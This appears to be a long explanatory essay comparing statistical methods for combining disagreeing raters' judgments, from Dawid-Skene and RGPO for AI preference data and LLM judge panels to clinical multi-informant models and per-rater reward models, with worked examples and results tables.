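Entropy is 1 when the vote is evenly split and 0 when it is unanimous. For a 3-2 vote by equally reliable raters, p is .6, the entropy is about .97 and the consistency is about .03. The last formula turns this consistency into a weight of .51, and a unanimous vote's consistency of 1 into a weight of .88. A unanimous comparison therefore counts only about 1.7 times as much as a 3-2 vote, despite the large gap in consistency.

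Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on helpfulness judgments from two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and they used 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, and compared each with the same method trained on equally weighted votes. They trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scored them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a language model compares the trained model's responses with those of an earlier GPT-4 model.

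RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. Most gains with DPO and IPO were a point or two. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2. With SimPO on HelpSteer2, RGPO raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.3 to 25.6 percent, still below the 31.6 percent from before any of this training.

Further tests with Llama and MultiPref help show where the gains come from. The "length-controlled" column adjusts for the benchmark's bias toward long responses.

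| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without low-confidence judgments | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the inferred labels | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The inferred labels account for most of the improvement. However, RGPO also labels more comparisons as ties and drops them, removing 29 percent of MultiPref compared with 12 percent under equal voting. It may help mainly by removing close calls. The comparison with low-confidence filtering doesn't rule this out, because that filter removed only about 4 percent of individual judgments. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes. RGPO also trained about 19 percent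 faster, probably because it used about 19 percent fewer comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also tried discounting contested votes more heavily by using the consistency s itself as the weight, which almost eliminates 3-2 votes. The length-controlled win rate fell back to 35.5 percent, the same as ordinary DPO. They think training became weaker and less stable because the weights were much smaller overall.

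The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because that dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment listed for each comparison as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but a position's reliability score may reflect several people's habits.

### Two parents and a teacher

Unlike the dentists, who were looking for the same thing in the same X-rays, a parent and a teacher may be judging different things from different evidence. To see what the model does with their reports, suppose a mother, a father and a teacher each answer yes or no to whether a child has a behavior problem, and each says yes for half of the children. The parents' answers correlate at .60 with each other and at .28 with the teacher's, as in the 1987 meta-analysis.

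If half of the children truly have a problem and each informant is equally accurate on both kinds of children, the correlation between two informants depends only on their accuracies:

correlation = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

The parents' correlation of .60 gives each parent a factor of √.60, or about .77, and an accuracy of about 89 percent. The teacher's factor is .28/.77, or about .36, which gives an accuracy of about 68 percent. The teacher looks much less accurate because no other rater agrees closely with the teacher.

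Now suppose that only the teacher reports a problem. The odds that the child has one are

(.68/.32) × (.11/.89)² ≈ .034

or a probability of about 3 percent. This pattern would occur in about 130 of every 1,000 children, and the model implies that only about four of them have a problem. Yet the teacher could be right about nearly all of them if they are disruptive only at school. The model has in effect defined the truth as whatever the parents agree on and counted the teacher's knowledge of school as error.

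A majority vote would also overrule the teacher, but it would leave the 2-1 split visible, while the Dawid-Skene model gives a near-certain answer. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem, because three informants provide just enough data to estimate the unknowns and none to test the assumptions. The same correlations could arise if the parents and teacher were all describing one truth but the parents shared a bias, perhaps because they had talked about the child at home.

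A second teacher would let the researcher test the model. The accuracies above predict that the two teachers' answers would correlate at only .13 (.36 squared). If they correlated at .60 instead, the researcher would know that the model had failed, but not whether this was because the children behaved differently at school or because each pair of informants shared a bias.

### Checking raters against known answers

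One reply is to include some items whose true answers are known, called gold labels. Researchers can then estimate each rater's error rates by counting mistakes on those items, instead of inferring the rates from agreement between raters. Gold labels can also expose a mistake that every rater makes. High average accuracy does not remove the need for them. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that labels that are 95 percent accurate can still badly bias a study if the errors are related to what is being studied.

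However, someone has to choose the criterion for gold labels. A psychologist who observed the children at home would find the parents accurate, and one who observed them in class might find the teacher accurate. The labels may also contain errors. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) note in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that the "gold standards" used for training are often biased and almost always noisy.

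### Modelling errors that raters share

Raters can err together because some items are hard. A blurred X-ray, for example, may mislead every dentist. Han and colleagues add item effects to the Dawid-Skene model, including one for difficulty, so that a wrong answer on a hard item counts less against the rater.

Shared preferences are more troublesome, as AI judges show. Developers often replace human raters with a panel of language models that score or compare responses. These models may have similar training data and therefore similar weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses the term "correlation collapse" for panels that agree confidently because of a shared bias. On questions from MMLU, an exam with known answers, the majority of a panel of 17 judges was wrong 23 percent of the time. If 17 judges were each right 70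 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time.

The Dawid-Skene model is vulnerable to this because it infers accuracy from agreement. Three judges who always give the same answer provide no more information than one, but the model counts them as three nearly perfect judges.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using panels of 11 to 20 fairly small language models. On six datasets with known human labels, the Dawid-Skene model was more accurate than a majority vote on three and less accurate on the other three. On two of the datasets where it did worse, the task was to judge which response was better or safer, and it was right about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the majority vote.

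The CARE method accounts for hidden factors other than quality that move several judges' scores together. Its simpler version starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how closely two judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are taken into account. It splits this inverse into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a part for a few hidden factors that affect many judges. On a set of reviews of scientific papers, one hidden factor that CARE separated from quality had a correlation of about .49 with review length. A second version, designed for yes/no labels and comparisons, was more accurate than the Dawid-Skene model on all six datasets.

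CARE still has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, it picks the one behind the strongest shared variation, assuming that biases are usually weaker or affect only some judges. If nearly all judges strongly preferred long answers, this rule could mistake length for quality. With two parents and a teacher, it would lean toward what the parents see. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard where the assumption is doubtful, but this again requires gold labels.

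A later comparison favors the older model. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the scores of five AI judges on three datasets and measured how well the combined scores ranked items in the same order as human ratings did. The Dawid-Skene model did better than both the plain average and CARE on all three:

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE | Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene lead over average with only 50 items |
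|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | .521 | .544 | .555 | +.003 |
| Dialogue responses | .672 | .688 | .695 | +.010 |
| Translations | .416 | .418 | .423 | −.003 |

The studies used different judges, tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but neither model is reliably better. The last column also shows how quickly the Dawid-Skene model loses its lead when data are scarce. Across 30 other randomly chosen panels, it did worse than the plain average on all three datasets when it had only 50 items. Ahn proposes a simpler model, AGORA, that describes each judge by one sensitivity and a set of thresholds on the rating scale. On a five-point scale, that takes five numbers per judge, compared with 25 cells in a confusion matrix. AGORA scored highest in both conditions on all three datasets. Its advantage over the plain average was larger when judges varied more in how well they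 agreed with the rest, as expected of a method that estimates each judge's reliability.

### Allowing more than one truth

Better models of error don't help if raters disagree because they want different things. Huang and colleagues anticipate this objection, writing that their latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and describing it as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting judgments into one signal. That description of the output is reasonable, but the calculation still treats every departure from the inferred preference as a rater's error. In one of their examples, two raters preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other, and RGPO labeled the first list as preferred.

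Consistent differences in taste can even lead EM to count some raters' votes in reverse. Suppose that in the job-rejection example, every comparison is between a practical response and a sympathetic one. Three raters choose the practical response 90 percent of the time, and two choose the sympathetic one 90 percent of the time. If EM starts from the vote shares, it will converge on the practical response as the true answer and estimate that the other two raters are right only 10 percent of the time. It will then treat their votes for one response as evidence for the other, as it would if they had confused the two buttons.

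When the raters split 3-2 along these lines, the model counts all five votes as evidence for the practical response and puts the odds for that response at 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. When all five choose the practical response, the odds are only 9³/9², or 9 to 1. The model therefore gives that response higher odds when the minority objects than when it agrees. RGPO's weights would not correct this, because the two dissenters' low reliability scores would raise the weight of the 3-2 split from .51 to about .78, close to that of a unanimous vote.

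Anthropologists have a test that would catch this case. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set out in 1986, uses how often people agree to estimate a group's shared answers and how well each member knows them. Before relying on the result, researchers check that a single factor accounts for most of the agreement and that everyone is positively related to it. This case would fail the check because the two raters who prefer sympathy would be negatively related to the factor. The parents' and teacher's ratings would pass because one factor fits their three correlations exactly.

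Royce Anders and Batchelder extended the theory in 2012 to groups with several sets of answers. Their model estimates which set each person follows and how well they know it. The five raters could then have two answer keys, and the two who prefer sympathy would count as reliable judges of their own. In the same year, Yuandong Tian and Jun Zhu proposed a model of "schools of thought" among online workers, for subjective tasks with more than one reasonable answer. It uses the sizes of the groups that form around the answers to estimate how reliable each worker is and how clear each task is. It doesn't assume a single true answer, but a worker with an unusual and sincere opinion can still look unreliable because few others share it.

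A model with two answer keys can show a developer that practical and sympathetic responses each have consistent supporters, but it doesn't determine which key a chatbot should follow. Finding the keys also requires raters who have judged many of the same items. MultiPref has four judgments per comparison, from 227 raters in total. If the comparisons were divided evenly, any two raters would have only two or three in common, far too few to tell from that pair's judgments alone whether they disagree by chance or because they hold different views.

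## The case for separating shared judgment from context and perspective

Averaging and latent-truth methods both divide an informant's report into truth and error, so both count a teacher's knowledge of school as error when nobody else shares it. In 2003 the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed a finer division for research on children's mental health:

report = trait + context + perspective + error

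The child's trait appears regardless of the setting or the informant. Context is the effect of the setting, and perspective is the effect of the informant's viewpoint, such as whether informants are describing themselves or someone else.

Researchers call this approach the Satellite Model, after satellite navigation. Charamut and colleagues explain that nobody can locate a target with one satellite, or with several in the same position, but that several in different known positions can locate it together. Kraemer and colleagues wanted researchers to choose informants just as deliberately, picking people likely to disagree for known reasons.

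### The mix-and-match rule

The researcher first draws up a grid of contexts and perspectives and places each available informant in it. For a school-age child, a simple grid has two of each:

| | At home | Away from home |
|---|---|---|
| Self | child | child |
| Other | mother | teacher |

The mother and the teacher share a perspective but see different settings. The mother and the child both know the home but describe it from different perspectives. Kraemer and colleagues combined the child's two reports into one because one person's errors tend to repeat.

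Kraemer and colleagues' "mix and match" rule requires every two contexts to have at least one perspective in common, and every two perspectives to have at least one context in common. With c contexts and p perspectives, this takes at least c + p − 1 informants, enough to fill one row and one column of the grid, which share a cell. Two contexts and two perspectives need three informants, and three of each need five. Few children have five people who can report on them reliably, so they advised against elaborate grids.

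Mother, father and teacher are among the most common informants in child research, but this combination fails the rule. All three describe someone else, so they offer no contrast between self and other. A researcher could redefine perspective as family against non-family, but then both parents are family who see the child at home, and the teacher is a non-family member who sees the child elsewhere. Any difference between the parents and the teacher could come from the setting or from the family tie. Adding a babysitter who looks after the child at home would help separate the two, because the babysitter shares the parents' setting but not their family tie. Adding a clinician would not, because clinicians, like teachers, are non-family and see the child away from home.

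Kraemer and colleagues considered one way to keep the mother, father and teacher as the three informants. If the teachers are mostly women, the researcher could define perspective as male or female. The mother and father would then share a context but differ in perspective, while the mother and teacher would share a perspective but differ in context. This formally satisfies the rule, but it works only if an informant's sex affects what they report.

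### Working out the scores

After collecting the three reports, the researcher runs a principal component analysis. This replaces the original scores with three uncorrelated weighted sums of them, called components. The first component has as much variance as possible, the second has as much as possible of what remains, and the third has the rest. If the researcher chose the informants well, the first component weights all three reports in the same direction and becomes the trait score. The other two are contrasts between informants and become the context and perspective scores.

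A small example is possible by hand. Suppose a mother, a teacher and a child each report on the child's behavior, the researcher has standardized each informant's scores, and every pair of informants correlates at .28. A set of weights forms a principal component if multiplying the correlation matrix by the weights gives back the same weights times a constant. That constant is the component's variance. With a weight of 1 for everyone, each row of the matrix gives

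1 + .28 + .28 = 1.56

so equal weights do form a component, with a variance of 1.56. The three reports have a total variance of 3, so this component accounts for 52 percent of it. Because the weights are equal, the trait score is just the plain average.

Two contrasts complete the set. One subtracts the mother's report from the teacher's, and the other subtracts the child's report from the average of the two adults' reports. Each has a variance of 1 − .28 = .72, or 24 percent of the total. Leaving aside how the software scales them, the scores are

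trait = (mother + teacher + child) / 3

context = teacher − mother

perspective = (mother + teacher) / 2 − child

Here are three invented children, with reports in standard deviations above average:

| Mother | Teacher | Child | Trait | Context | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

These children would all get the same composite score. The context score distinguishes the child with problems at school from the one with problems at home, and the perspective score identifies the child who reports less trouble than either adult does. But the three scores contain exactly the same information as the three reports, so a regression using all three scores would predict no better than one using the original reports.

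### Why the choice of informants matters more than the calculation

Another flaw in the example is that the two contrasts have the same variance, so the analysis gives no reason to prefer them to other pairs. "Child minus mother" and "teacher minus the average of mother and child" would fit equally well, and neither is a pure measure of context or perspective. In real data the correlations are never exactly equal, but small differences may be due to chance. In a sample of 134 children, a correlation of .28 has a standard error of about .08.

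The intended scores emerge when the mother and the teacher agree less with each other than either does with the child. Suppose the child's ratings correlate at .35 with each adult's, and the adults' ratings correlate at .20 with each other. The contrast between teacher and mother then has a variance of .80, and the contrast between the child and the adults has a variance of about .60. This pattern is plausible when the child knows both settings and each adult knows only one.

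The average correlations given earlier (.27 for parents with teachers, .25 for parents with children and .20 for children with teachers) don't follow it. Here the first component is still close to a plain average, but the second mainly contrasts the child with the teacher, who differ in both context and perspective, and gives the parent almost no weight. The third contrasts the parent with the other two. It would therefore be a mistake to label the second and third components "context" and "perspective".

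The results for mother, father and teacher are clearer but less useful. If the parents correlate at .60 with each other and at .28 with the teacher, the first component gives each parent about 1.4 times the teacher's weight, so the trait score is weighted toward behavior at home. The second component contrasts the teacher with both parents, which mixes setting with family relationship, and the third contrasts the mother with the father.

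So the method depends mostly on which informants the researcher chooses. A plain average of reports from mother, teacher and child can serve as a trait score because the effects of home and school offset each other. Neither an average nor a principal component of reports from mother, father and teacher can serve that purpose. The same would presumably apply to a panel of AI raters.

### Testing what the components measure

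Principal component analysis produces components from any data, and the researcher names them. Charamut and colleagues raise this objection themselves, accusing earlier users of the Satellite Model of the "naming fallacy", assuming that a factor measures whatever its label suggests.

Research on the "p factor", a supposed general tendency toward mental illness, shows that a factor can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. *How Robust Is the p Factor?* analyzed three samples of young people, each with reports from three informants. When the analysis used several informants instead of one, support for the p factor weakened, and the "general" factor in one common type of model mostly reflected externalizing problems.

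Charamut and colleagues reply that researchers can test whether a score measures what its name says. A context score should be related to outside measures taken in a particular setting, and a perspective score should be related to measures taken from a particular viewpoint. *Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports*, an earlier study, tested how well the trait score worked for social anxiety in 127 adolescents. Charamut and colleagues examined all three scores across six questionnaires.

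The study included 134 adolescents aged 14 and 15, a third of whom had come for an assessment of social anxiety. Each adolescent and a parent separately filled in questionnaires about the adolescent's anxiety when talking to people, social phobia, fear of being judged, avoidance, impairment in daily life, and depression. The researchers also needed a third informant who saw the adolescent away from home, much as a peer would, so the adolescents gave a short speech and spent about 20 minutes in role-play and conversation with young-looking research assistants who acted as unfamiliar peers. Untrained observers who had never met the adolescents watched recordings of these tasks and filled in the same questionnaires.

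The parent and the observer agreed least on all six questionnaires, as the method requires. Their correlations ran from −.07 to .24, while those between adolescent and parent ran from .27 to .39. The loadings, which are the correlations between each informant's report and each component, had the expected signs, but their sizes varied. Two of the questionnaires show the range:

| Questionnaire | Component | Adolescent | Parent | Observer |
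|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety when talking to people | Trait | .79 | .74 | .68 |
| | Context | −.15 | −.49 | .71 |
| | Perspective | −.59 | .46 | .19 |
| Depression | Trait | .82 | .79 | .23 |
| | Context | −.01 | −.27 | .96 |
| | Perspective | −.57 | .55 | .15 |

For anxiety when talking to people, the components closely resemble those Kraemer and colleagues described. For depression, the trait score is mostly what the adolescent and parent agree on, and the context score comes almost entirely from the observer's report. This makes sense because a stranger can hardly tell from a short recording whether a teenager feels guilty.

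Charamut and colleagues then added up each component across the six questionnaires. The totals were internally consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the parts of a scale move together, was .90 for trait, .84 for context and .83 for perspective. The pattern of disagreement in a family therefore carries over from one questionnaire to the next, but these figures don't establish why, because a parent who exaggerates every kind of problem would also produce a consistent pattern.

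The scores also leave out differences in informants' average ratings. On the 0-to-80 questionnaire about anxiety when talking to people, the average rating was 42 from observers, 28 from adolescents, and 27 from parents. Standardizing each informant's scores before the analysis removes these differences.

### What the outside measures showed

The test of the names used criteria from three sources. Trained raters judged the adolescents' anxiety and social skills from the recordings. Parents reported how much they argued with the adolescent over topics like chores and homework. The adolescents used pictures to rate how tense they felt at rest, before the tasks began. A high context score means the observer reported more problems than the parent did, and a high perspective score means the parent and observer reported more than the adolescent did.

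| Criterion | Trait | Context | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, judged by trained raters | .51 | .24 | .02 |
| Social skills, judged by trained raters | −.48 | −.28 | −.11 |
| Conflict at home, reported by parents | .13 | −.27 | .25 |
| Tension at rest, reported by adolescents | .38 | .02 | −.27 |

Correlations between −.13 and .13 in this table were not statistically significant. The others matched the researchers' predictions, except that they hadn't expected the trait score to be related to tension at rest. They explained that result afterwards by citing earlier studies in which several informants' reports were related to adolescents' tension.

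The trait score's link with the trained raters' judgments is the strongest evidence here, because those raters had supplied none of the questionnaires. The trait score explained 26 percent of the variation in judged anxiety, and the context score added another 6 percent. The additional 6 percent is harder to interpret because the trained raters and the untrained observers had watched the same kind of staged encounters. It might reflect how an adolescent behaved in those 20 minutes rather than how they generally behave away from home.

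The other two criteria came from people who had also filled in the questionnaires. Parents who reported more problems than the other informants also reported more conflict. Their children may really have been more difficult at home, but the result would be the same if these parents tended to see trouble. The figures for tension can be explained even more simply. If tension were related only to the adolescents' own questionnaires, then given the loadings and the trait correlation of .38, we would expect it to correlate at about −.3 with perspective and about 0 with context. The study found −.27 and .02.

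The study makes it likely that the trait score measures something real about social anxiety, and it gives some support to the context score. It provides little evidence that the perspective score measures more than who filled in the form. A stronger test would use criteria from people who hadn't already filled in the form, such as a relative who reports on conflict at home. Charamut and colleagues say that clinicians can't yet use the scores for individual patients, because that would require norms from large representative samples and a check that the scores mean the same thing in single cases.

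### Removing context or keeping it

Kraemer and colleagues calculated context and perspective mainly so they could remove them and measure the trait better. They designed both scores to carry no information about the trait itself, but thought the scores could be interesting in their own right. For example, a large gap between a child's self-report and other people's reports might mean that the child has little insight into their own behavior, or that the adults don't notice how the child feels.

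Andres De Los Reyes, who designed the 2022 study, uses the same calculation for a different purpose. He and his coauthors regard context and perspective as findings about the young person that a clinician should keep. A context-free score may be ideal for studying the causes of social anxiety across a population. But a clinician deciding whether to work with a family or a school needs to know where the problem occurs, which the trait score alone can't show.

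### The trifactor model

Daniel Bauer and colleagues introduced another way of separating shared from individual judgment in 2013. Their trifactor model works with the answers to individual questions instead of total scores. For question i, informant r and child t, it assumes

g(expected answer) = ν + a × C(t) + b × P(r,t) + d × S(i,t)

C is the common factor, which affects every informant's answers about the child. P is one informant's perspective factor, which affects all of that person's answers. S is specific to one question, such as whether the child cries a lot, and affects every informant's answer to it. The weights a, b and d determine how strongly each factor affects the answer, and ν is the answer's baseline. The function g adapts the formula to yes/no answers or rating scales. In the basic version, all the factors are uncorrelated.

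Soland and Kuhfeld (2021), in *Examining the performance of the trifactor model for multiple raters*, describe the trifactor model as an attempt to give applied researchers a straightforward method. The model is still much larger than the Satellite Model. When two informants answer 13 questions, it requires 16 factors: one common factor, two perspective factors and 13 specific factors.

Bauer and colleagues fitted a model of this size to mothers' and fathers' answers about sadness and worry in 1,080 children and adolescents. The question about being sad or depressed had a standardized weight of .64 on the common factor and .51 on the perspective factor. The question "Has to be perfect" had weights of .08 and .50. Answers to it correlated with answers to the other questions almost entirely because of each parent's own perspective, so it measured very little of the sadness and worry that both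 parents saw. It would have looked like a reasonable question in an analysis of only one parent's answers.

Researchers can also use the model to relate each factor to facts about the family. When a parent had a history of depression, the child's common score was about a third of a standard deviation higher, and that parent's perspective score was about half a standard deviation higher. Bauer and colleagues concluded that these children had more problems and that their depressed parents overstated those problems. However, some children may also behave worse around the depressed parent.

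In the trifactor model, the perspective factor has a broader meaning than in the Satellite Model. It contains everything that only one informant reports, including the effects of bias, a different role and knowledge of a setting that nobody else sees. Researchers who keep only the common score discard all of it. *Bias versus Context Models for Integrating Multi-Informant Reports of Youth Mental Health* therefore groups the trifactor model with approaches that treat disagreement as bias, and the Satellite Model with those that treat it as a sign of real differences between settings. In its review of 47 studies, those using the Satellite Model's trait score were more likely to include informants who saw the child in different places, and tended to have more informants.

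The trifactor model's assumption is more reasonable for two parents who see the child in the same home than for a parent and a teacher. But the common factor then represents the parents' shared view, which may not describe the child's behavior in other settings. If a teacher also rates the child, the researcher can let the parents' perspective factors correlate so that agreement specific to the parents doesn't dominate the common factor. This changes what the common factor means, and the researcher has to justify it based on what is known about the informants.

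### Taking one informant as the reference

Researchers can also do without a common score. Eid, Geiser and Koch (2025), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*, give the example of a client who describes their own feelings and a psychotherapist who rates the same client. Neither report can replace the other, and neither is automatically correct. Researchers can handle such cases with a model Eid proposed in 2000, choosing one informant as the reference and measuring how far the others depart from that person's view.

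If the mother is the reference, each of the teacher's ratings has three parts:

teacher's rating = part predictable from the mother's view + part specific to the teacher + random error

The trait factor is defined as the mother's view of the child, with random error removed. This largely avoids the naming problem, because the researcher doesn't have to guess what the factor represents. However, the results depend on the choice of reference.

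*Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* shows how much a model's results can change with the choice of reference informant. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated 369 Portuguese preschool children on social competence, aggression and anxious withdrawal. The researchers fitted the model three times, with each type of informant as the reference once.

With the teacher's view as the reference, the parents' ratings loaded below .40 on it for every question except the one about hitting. A loading of .40 means the teacher's view accounts for 16 percent of the variation in a parent's answers. The mother-specific and father-specific parts of the ratings correlated at .71 to .82, so when a mother rated a child higher than the teacher's view predicted, the father usually did too.

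When the mother was the reference, the father's ratings had loadings above .52 on her view for all but one question, while the teacher's loadings again stayed below .40 except for hitting. The parts specific to the father and the teacher were not significantly related. The same agreement between parents had appeared in the first analysis as a shared departure from the teacher's view, and it appeared in the second as the father confirming the mother's view. A researcher who published only one analysis could make either the parents or the teacher look like outliers.

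## The case for modelling each rater in the reward model

All the clinical models above depend on knowing which informant gave which report. Pooling raters' comparisons of AI responses discards the equivalent record of who made each one. The strongest argument for keeping that record is a proof that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to identify the response raters value most on average.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved this for populations with at least two types of rater, whose chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with how much they prefer it, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier proof covered only raters who never choose against their own preference. The newer proof shows that no algorithm can rely on noisy choices either, even though such choices helped the minority in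 the college-admissions example.

### Why anonymous comparisons fall short

Suppose two populations of Bradley-Terry raters compare responses A and B. In each, 80 percent of raters mildly prefer one response and 20 percent strongly prefer the other.

| | Majority chooses A | Minority chooses A | All raters choose A | A's average lead in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 60% | 10% | 50% | −0.12 |
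| Second population | 40% | 90% | 50% | +0.12 |

B is better on average in the first population and A is better in the second. A developer who sees only anonymous choices gets an even split from both, and even a million more choices wouldn't show which population they came from.

Shirali and colleagues extend this to any ranking in one of their proofs. They start with any population, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and add indifferent raters until the original ones make up only 1 percent. The average utilities stay the same, but at least 99 percent of the choices are coin flips. A larger multiplier, with more indifferent raters to match, brings the data arbitrarily close to pure coin flips, whatever the true ranking.

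### What a little information about raters buys

Developers can learn more by linking just two judgments from the same person. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that repeat judgments can be used to measure how much of the disagreement is persistent, by comparing how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater contradicts their own earlier answer. In the first population above, two different raters disagree 50 percent of the time, but a rater who judges the same pair twice gives conflicting answers only 42 percent of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50 percent. The method assumes that raters don't remember and repeat their first answer, and Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data.

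However, the second population also gives 50 and 42 percent. Two answers per person are enough to show that raters differ, but not which response is better on average. A third answer would separate the two populations, because the probability that a rater chooses A all three times is 17.3 percent in the first and 19.7 percent in the second.

Shirali and colleagues use linked judgments to correct direct preference optimization (DPO). If m is A's average lead in utility, V is the variance of that lead across raters, and σ is the logistic function, then

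P(A chosen over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The second term can be used once V is estimated from the linked judgments. In the college-admissions example, pooled training put response B ahead by 0.17 points when the true average lead was 0.6. The correction would raise the estimate to about 0.32. In the two populations above, the correction would have no effect, because σ″ is zero when the choices split evenly.

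A developer could go further and have one rater of every type judge every pair. The comparisons on which all of them agree then reveal the average. If Δ is a rater's utility for A minus their utility for B, the odds that all n raters choose A rather than all choosing B are

exp(Δ₁) × exp(Δ₂) × ... × exp(Δₙ) = exp(n × average Δ)

Training on the unanimous comparisons alone therefore finds the right answer but discards the rest of the data. Ten raters who were each nearly indifferent would all agree on only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss function that trains the language model directly must discard the contested comparisons to find the right answer.

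One test of the unanimous method used three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. For each pair of texts, the simulation kept drawing new choices until the three types agreed. Real raters would hardly tolerate being asked to compare the same pair repeatedly.

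Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for further training. This uses every comparison but takes more computing and storage. Modelling raters separately can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer who wants a single chatbot for everyone.

### Three designs

The simplest design keeps one reward model and gives each rater an offset and a slope, to allow for generous raters and for raters who use only part of the scale.

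A richer design gives each rater or group a separate output on a shared network. In 2022, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained such a network to predict each annotator's labels for tasks such as detecting abusive language. The same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", which predicts how individual annotators would label an item and lets the developer choose whose predictions count. Developers can group raters by what they say about themselves or by the choices they make. An and Du describe recent extensions of DPO that use expectation-maximization, the algorithm behind the Dawid-Skene model, to infer hidden types of rater and train a version of the language model for each type.

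The third design, now the most common in research on personalized reward models, describes each rater by a short list of weights, or vector. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) sets out the usual structure, in which all users share one representation of the responses and each has their own weights:

score for rater u = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + ...

In the job-rejection example, suppose the features are practicality and warmth. The list of changes scores 2 for practicality and 0 for warmth, and the sympathetic reply scores 0 and 2. A rater who weights practicality at 1 and warmth at 0.5 gives the list 2 points and the sympathetic reply 1, so they choose the list 73 percent of the time. A rater with the weights reversed chooses the sympathetic reply just as often. In practice the network learns the features, and they rarely have such clear names.

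Once the features are fixed, fitting a new rater is an ordinary logistic regression. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen comparisons are enough to adapt the model to a new rater. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar method called PReF. Avinandan Bose and colleagues (2025) proposed another, Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), which requires each rater's weights to be positive and sum to 1. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a rater's vector from a sample of their choices.

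### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

The offset-and-slope design has the most detailed recent test. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from an ordinary pooled reward model and fits a separate line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward score + offset + error

Fitting every line independently would give unreliable results for raters with little data. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, therefore moves each rater's slope and offset toward the population's:

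estimate used = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × population estimate

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes or offsets across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. For the offset, V is the error variance divided by the number of ratings. For the slope, V is that same quantity divided by the variance of the reward scores for the responses the rater saw. If raters differ a lot or this one has given many ratings, ω is close to 1.

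Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the responses from 0 to 100. The estimated standard deviations were 10.8 for offsets, 5.1 for slopes, and 23.5 points for the error.

These figures are enough for a worked example. Suppose the population line gives an average response 60 points and adds 8 points for each unit of reward. Two raters have their own fitted lines at 80 points and 14 per unit, one after 6 ratings and the other after 60. If the reward scores each rater saw have a variance of 1, the method gives:

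| | Rater with 6 ratings | Rater with 60 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance of offset and slope | 92 | 9.2 |
| ω for the offset | .56 | .93 |
| Offset used | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| ω for the slope | .22 | .74 |
| Slope used | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Predicted rating, one unit above average | 80 | 91 |

The population line would predict 68 for this response, and each rater's own line would predict 94. The method weights the second rater's own record heavily but attributes much of the first rater's apparent generosity to chance.

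On PRISM, Raj compared four ways of predicting ratings that the calibration hadn't used, for 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each:

| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from population line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for the population | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line per rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting raters separately, and shrinkage adds only 0.4 points on average. The typical error is still large, at 23 points on a 100-point scale. The gain fell to 7.55 percent when the test used each rater's latest ratings, and to 5.88 percent when it used whole conversations left out of the calibration. Part of the original gain may therefore come from similarities between ratings within one conversation.

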